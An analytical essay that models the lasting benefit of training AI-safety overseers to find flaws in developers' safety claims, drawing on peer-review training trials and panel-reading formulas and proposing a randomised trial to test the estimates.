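The lasting gain from a course is the gain at the end of the course in percentage points (E), multiplied by the share of that gain that people still remember (R), the share of the content that is still valid (V) and the share of occasions on which people use the skill (U). If a course raises the share of flaws found by 10 points, and R, V and U are 0.6, 0.85 and 0.6, the lasting gain is 3.1 points.

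### A starting figure from the *BMJ* trial

The *BMJ* trial is the best place to start, because its participants searched technical documents for planted errors. In the last test, according to Cochrane, untrained reviewers found on average 2.7 of the nine major errors (30%) and trained reviewers found 3.25 (36%), a gain of 6 percentage points.

E has to come from the earlier test, two to three months after the training, when the two trained groups found an average of 3.05 errors and the untrained group 2.13, a gain of 10 points. The 6-point gain comes from a test eight to nine months after the training, so it already reflects forgetting, and a further deduction would count that twice. Dividing the later gain by the earlier one gives a measured value for R of 0.6. This value is rough, since the gap narrowed mainly because the untrained reviewers improved.

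We can learn little from the trial about the other two inputs. U was close to 1 because Schroter and colleagues told the reviewers that the papers were part of the study, which gave everyone a reason to use what they had learned. V was also close to 1, since the rules for running a fair trial do not change in eight months.

Readers can make the same mistake on a larger scale with trials of medical practice. The median gain of 4 points that Cochrane reported is based on what doctors did in practice, including those who skipped the course, forgot it or never applied it.

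| Starting figure | Losses it already includes | What is left to apply |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points (*BMJ*, second paper) | Two to three months of forgetting | R, V and U |
| 6 points (*BMJ*, third paper) | Eight to nine months of forgetting | V and U |
| 4 points (medical practice) | Non-attendance, forgetting and non-use | V |

An organiser who multiplied the 6 points by all three factors would end up with 1.8 points instead of 3.1.

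### Three programmes

The briefing lasts two hours and consists of a talk and questions. In the two-day short course, participants practise on flawed documents. In the year-long programme, participants spend half a day each month reviewing a short safety claim with planted flaws, receive the list of flaws the next day, and take a test every quarter. The table gives low, middle and high values for each input, assuming the filing arrives about eight months after the training ends.

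| Input | Two-hour briefing | Two-day course | Year of monthly cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, gain at the end (points) | 0, 4, 10 (assumed) | 5, 10, 15 (measured, for a one-day course) | 3, 15, 25 (assumed) |
| R, share remembered | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 (assumed) | 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 (middle value measured) | 0.6, 0.8, 0.95 (assumed) |
| V, share still valid | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 (assumed) | 0.7, 0.85, 0.95 (assumed) | 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 (assumed) |
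| U, share of occasions used | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 (assumed) | 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 (assumed) | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 (assumed) |
| Lasting gain (points) | 0, 0.7, 4.4 | 0.6, 3.1, 9.1 | 0.7, 7.6, 20.3 |

For the two-day course, the low and high values of E are the lowest and highest limits of the *BMJ* trial's confidence intervals. Longer courses have not reliably worked better than shorter ones, so the second day adds nothing to the estimate.

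The trials closest to a briefing had conflicting results. A four-hour workshop made no difference to reviewers' scores in *Effect of attendance at a training session on peer reviewer quality*, but Sattler and colleagues found that a short video made grant reviewers' scoring more accurate. The middle value of 4 points is a guess between these results.

The effect of the year-long programme is the most uncertain of the three. Houry and colleagues found that mentoring over three reviews did not help new reviewers, and trainee neurologists who reviewed papers with planted errors for a year did not clearly improve either. But the recruits in Pakistan who studied econometrics scored 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations higher in later exams. *Keep calm and carry on* (Houghton, 2022) gives the standard deviation in the *BMJ* trial as 1.8 to 1.9 errors, so an equally large improvement in that trial would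 be 10 to 16 points. Schroter and colleagues also cite observational research in which reviewers with extended training in epidemiology and statistics did better.

The high value of 25 points is based on *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*. Trained junior researchers checked about 120 reports of medical trials, using an online tool that took them through a checklist item by item. They caught 84% of the inadequately reported items, compared with 19% for the journals' usual reviewers. They also wrongly objected to 37% of the adequately reported items, compared with 20% for the usual reviewers. Even 25 points is generous, because the usual reviewers probably had other things to look for, and checking whether a paper reports something is easier than judging whether it is sound.

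Some evidence on V comes from developers' safety frameworks, in which they define dangerous capabilities and promise to test for them. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) followed 710 commitments through twelve revisions of these frameworks. In a separate check of one small revision by Anthropic, 5 of 61 commitments changed materially. If a framework had three revisions of that size in a year, each changing a random selection of commitments, about 77% of the commitments would remain as a course had described them.

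Former participants may not notice when developers revise their commitments. Zhu found that developers' accounts of a revision did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes, and did not mention 30% of them at all. Three quarters of all the changes weakened or removed a commitment. An official who took a course last year is therefore likely to believe that a developer still promises a test it has since dropped. The percentages are approximate because Zhu used a language model for the first round of coding and then checked about a third of the entries by hand. Organisers who update their course from developers' announcements will miss many of these changes, and would need to compare the old and new documents to find them.

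Nobody has measured U for overseers. The nearest figure is from the telephone survey of statistics students, in which only 37% gave a statistical answer without being prompted. A middle value of 0.6 may therefore be too high.

### How far to trust the totals

The four inputs are unlikely to all be at their worst, as in the low totals, or all at their best, as in the high totals. If the errors in the inputs are unrelated, a more realistic range is about 1 to 5.5 points for the two-day course and 1 to 14 points for the year-long programme.

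For the two-day course, E matters most. Raising it from its low to its high value, with the others held at their middle values, increases the result from 1.5 to 4.6 points. Doing the same for either R or U increases it from 2.0 to 4.1, and for V from 2.5 to 3.4. An organiser with one spare week would therefore gain more by improving the exercises or arranging a follow-up than by updating the slides.

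The middle estimate for the two-day course, 3.1 points, is close to the median of 4 from medical practice. This similarity is only mildly reassuring, because the two figures measure different things and one relies on two assumed inputs.

All the totals are for people who complete the programme, and most of the trainee neurologists did not. If half of an agency's staff drop out of the monthly cases early and gain nothing, the average gain falls from 7.6 points to 3.8, hardly more than the gain from the two-day course.

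### Regulators, auditors and legislators

Overseers differ mainly in how often they read safety claims, which affects both how well they remember the training and how much they use it. In the table, E and V stay at their middle values while R and U vary between groups, and all of these values are assumptions. The regulators' column repeats the estimates above.

| Lasting gain in points (R, U) | Regulator | Auditor | Legislator or aide |
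|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hour briefing | 0.7 (0.5, 0.5) | 1.2 (0.6, 0.7) | 0.3 (0.3, 0.3) |
| Two-day course | 3.1 (0.6, 0.6) | 4.8 (0.7, 0.8) | 1.0 (0.4, 0.3) |
| Year of monthly cases | 7.6 (0.8, 0.7) | 9.8 (0.85, 0.85) | 3.8 (0.7, 0.4) |

Auditors do best because they examine claims for a living and their employers can require them to follow a set procedure. Their advantage may be smaller than it looks because many of them already know what a course would teach.

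A regulator who reads ten filings a year, each with three serious flaws, would find about one more flaw a year after the two-day course, which works out to about 17 hours of training per additional flaw. The briefing takes only about 10 hours per additional flaw, but the regulator would find just one more every five years. After the year-long programme, the regulator would find a little over two more a year, at about 21 hours each. A legislative aide who reads one such filing a year would need more than 500 hours of two-day courses for each additional flaw. Training aides to find flaws is therefore a poor use of their time, although they may need training for other reasons, such as voting on thresholds.

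### Whether results from medicine carry over

These estimates borrow from fields in which training had several advantages, and AI oversight lacks some of them.

Medical researchers usually know the right answer because a guideline states it, but in AI oversight a claim may not even define its terms. The six specialists in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* had to write their own definition of severe harm because the developer's document did not contain one. They settled on losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. A trained official may well notice that a definition is missing, but two trained officials could define the term differently and then disagree about whether the tests were adequate. The estimates apply only to flaws on which specialists would agree, which are only part of an overseer's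 work.

Prompt feedback matters less for the briefing and the short course, since the *BMJ*'s reviewers improved without any, but the year-long programme depends on it. Organisers can't get it from real filings, so they have to write cases with known flaws or borrow cases that others have already worked through. The reviewers of DeepMind's argument recommend that new teams practise on a small safety case that another team has assessed, then compare the two sets of findings.

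The complexity of oversight is the most likely reason for the estimate to be wrong. In the 2009 version of Cochrane's review, meetings had no effect on highly complex behaviour, and reading a safety case is highly complex. The *BMJ* trial is more encouraging, because its reviewers got better at finding errors in papers, which is also complex. But they were researchers, and many overseers are not. In the DeepMind review, the number of problems people noticed on a first reading clearly depended on their experience with AI, model testing and safety assurance. If officials without that experience gain only half as much as the *BMJ*'s reviewers did, the two-day course is worth about 1.5 points.

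A teacher with a stake in the verdict could make E negative. The *BMJ*'s editors gained nothing from whether the test papers were accepted or rejected. But if a developer's own course makes officials slightly more trusting, the share of flaws they find might drop from 30% to 27%. Good teaching would then do more harm, because officials would remember the lesson for longer. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to observe a cooling-off period when moving between industry and auditing. Agencies could ask the same of people who teach their staff.

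### If a briefing only has to prompt a referral

Organisers of briefings could fairly reply that they want officials to ask better questions and know whom to call, and never meant to teach them to find flaws. A test that counts the flaws officials find would not measure whether a briefing achieved those aims.

This defence is stronger than the 0.7-point figure suggests. If an official finds 30% of the flaws in a filing, a specialist finds 60%, and they find them independently, together they find 72%, 42 points more than the official alone. Each 10-point rise in the share of filings that officials pass to a specialist would therefore add 4.2 points to the average share of flaws found. A briefing that produced such a rise would be worth more than the two-day course.

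A rise of 10 points is plausible, because the 45-minute session for Brazilian mayors increased the use of reminder letters by that much, and "call this person before you approve a filing" is an equally simple message. However, the agency needs a specialist with time to read the filings, and officials have to refer the right ones. If they refer sound and weak filings equally often, the specialist will spend many days on sound filings, and the agency could do as well by picking filings at random without a briefing.

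Organisers who use this defence should be willing to test it. They could record how many filings officials referred before and after the briefing, compare those numbers with the numbers for colleagues who had not yet attended, and check how many of the referred filings had serious flaws.

### Training three readers or adding a fourth

An agency can also find more flaws by having several people read each filing. If each of *n* readers finds a share *p* of the flaws, independently of the others, then together they find

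1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If three untrained readers each find 30% of the errors independently, together they find 66% (1 − 0.7³). Training all three to the 36% that the *BMJ*'s reviewers reached raises the total to 74%, while adding a fourth untrained reader instead raises it to 76%.

Usability researchers have long relied on this effect. Nielsen and Molich (1990), in *Heuristic evaluation of user interfaces*, found that single evaluators noticed only 20 to 51% of the problems in a design, but that combined lists from three to five people did rather well. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, report that a similar formula fitted the results of 11 studies. The starting value of 30% also looks typical, since *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) gives 30% as the median share of defects that software inspections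 find, with results from 8.5% to 92.7%.

The extra reader has a clearer lead if training adds only 3 points, the middle estimate, since three readers at 33% find 70%. But a fourth reader has to read every filing, whereas a course takes time only once. If reading a filing takes two days, an agency with ten filings a year would need 20 days for a fourth reader, who adds 10 points, or 6 days to train three readers, which adds 4 points. Training then gives slightly more per day, leaving aside the cost of the teacher. With two filings a year, the fourth reader would need only 4 days and would be a far better use of time.

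The formula overestimates how many flaws a panel finds when some flaws are much harder to see than others. Schroter and colleagues found that the *BMJ*'s reviewers tended to overlook the same kinds of error, so additional readers mostly find the easy flaws again. The last column below assumes that each reader has a 60% chance of finding a flaw in the easiest third, 25% in the middle third and 5% in the hardest third, which still averages 30%.

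| Panel | Every flaw equally hard | Some flaws much harder |
|---|---|---|
| Three untrained readers | 66% | 55% |
| Four untrained readers | 76% | 61% |
| Three readers trained to 36%, gaining equally on every flaw | 74% | 64% |
| Three readers trained to 36%, gaining mostly on easy flaws | 74% | 60% |

Training improves a panel more than adding a fourth reader does if it helps people see flaws that everybody overlooks, and otherwise helps about as much. A course for a panel should therefore focus on what readers usually miss, such as tests that do not match real conditions of use, even if participants find familiar flaws more satisfying to practise on.

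Readers can also share a bias. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a digest from the European Association of Science Editors, summarises a trial in which 210 reviewers read one of two versions of a paper that differed only in whether the treatment had worked. Reviewers found fewer errors in the version with a positive result and gave its identical methods higher marks. A panel whose members all hope that a new model is safe may be similarly lenient.

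Discussion before reading causes a similar problem, because people then look where the first speaker looked. The reviewers of DeepMind's argument each read it alone and wrote down their doubts before they met. Their combined first list contained many of the problems they spent the following weeks working out in detail, and a few they never developed. They had studied the review method only the week before, which is encouraging for short preparation, although all six had strong technical backgrounds.

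There is also a limit to how many readers are useful. *Simulation-Based Risk Reduction for Planning Inspections* (2014) used a computer model of software inspection and found that two to four inspectors was the best number once their time was taken into account, and that beyond seven they found hardly anything new. More readers also raise more false objections. If three readers each independently object to 10% of the sound points in a filing, together they object to about 27%, so somebody has to sort the combined list before it goes to the developer.

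The overlap between readers' lists gives an idea of how many flaws everyone missed. If one reader finds four flaws, another finds three, and two flaws are on both lists, the estimated total is 4 × 3 ÷ 2 = 6. The readers have found five different flaws, so about one is probably left. According to *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014), reliable estimates need at least four readers. The method underestimates the total when some flaws are very hard to see, since the easy ones create most of the overlap.

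The additional reader could be an AI system. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test of several systems on real papers with inserted errors. Two of them detected 80% and 91% of the numerical errors, a far larger share than human reviewers typically find of errors of any kind. On astrophysics papers, the correlations between different systems' detections ranged from 0.2 to 0.54, so a second system still catches some of what the first one misses. But numerical errors are probably the easiest kind for a machine to detect, and the result is little evidence of whether it would notice that a developer had left out a test. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' mistakes are more alike when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. An agency that uses two AI readers should therefore choose them from different developers, neither of which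 submitted the filing under review.

### A trial that would check the estimate

Most of the inputs above are assumptions, and a single trial could replace several of them with measurements. Agencies would randomly assign volunteers to the two-day course or a waiting list. People on the waiting list would take the course only after the last test, so that the trial keeps an untrained comparison group.

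Everyone would take a test one week, six months and twelve months after the course. In each test, participants would read two short safety claims, one with nine planted flaws and one sound, and decide whether to accept each claim, ask for more information or challenge it. Researchers would count the flaws participants found and their mistaken objections to the sound claim. A computer should assign the claims to the three dates in a different order for each participant, so that differences in difficulty are not mistaken for forgetting.

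Writing the claims would take most of the preparation. Published reviews, such as the one of DeepMind's argument, are a good source of realistic flaws. Independent specialists should read the drafts without knowing which flaws the writers planted, and the researchers should keep only the flaws that most of the specialists consider serious. Their reading would also reveal accidental flaws in the claims that are supposed to be sound. The teachers must not see any of the claims beforehand.

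Repeated testing may itself teach people something, as the untrained *BMJ* reviewers' improvement suggests. To measure this, researchers could leave a third of the waiting list untested until the twelve-month test and compare that group with the rest.

The number of participants depends on the size of the effect relative to the spread of the scores:

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here d is the standardised mean difference. The two numbers in brackets limit the risk of a false positive to 5% and give the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. In the final test of the *BMJ* trial, trained reviewers found 0.55 more errors, with a standard deviation of about 1.85, so d is 0.3 and each group needs about 175 people. Schroter and colleagues planned their trial in much the same way. They calculated that they needed 190 reviewers per group for a 90% chance of detecting a difference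 of 0.4 on their quality scale, with a standard deviation of 1.2.

Dropouts raise the number of officials needed. The *BMJ* trial kept 418 of its 609 reviewers, and at that rate agencies would have to recruit about 510 officials to end up with 350. Stanford's boot camp would need 21 years to train that many congressional staff, so several agencies, probably in several countries, would have to take part. Testing people before the course reduces the number needed, because researchers can then allow for how good each person already was. If scores before and after the course have a correlation of 0.5, each group needs about 130 people instead of 175.

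Smaller effects require far larger trials, since halving the effect quadruples the number of people.

| Effect to detect | Gain (points) | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| As large as in the *BMJ* trial's last test | 6.1 | 175 |
| Two-day course, announced test | 5.1 | 255 |
| Two-day course, ordinary work | 3.1 | 700 |
| Year of monthly cases, ordinary work | 7.6 | 115 |
| Two-hour briefing, ordinary work | 0.7 | More than 13,000 |

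Nobody will run the last of these trials. If the estimate for briefings is right, no feasible study of flaw-finding will show that briefings work, and organisers should study referrals instead.

An announced test shows whether people can find flaws, but not whether they look for them in a busy week, so it leaves U unmeasured. If staff agree in advance, an agency could add a flawed filing to their normal work during the year without telling them when. This takes working time and would irritate people if done often, so agencies might do it once, with a short filing, and tell staff the result the same week.

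The researchers should also write down beforehand which results would overturn the estimate. A gain of less than 5 points after one week would be below the low value of E for the two-day course. If officials kept more than 80% of that first week's gain after a year, they would be forgetting less than the estimate assumes, and the argument for a year of monthly cases would be weaker.
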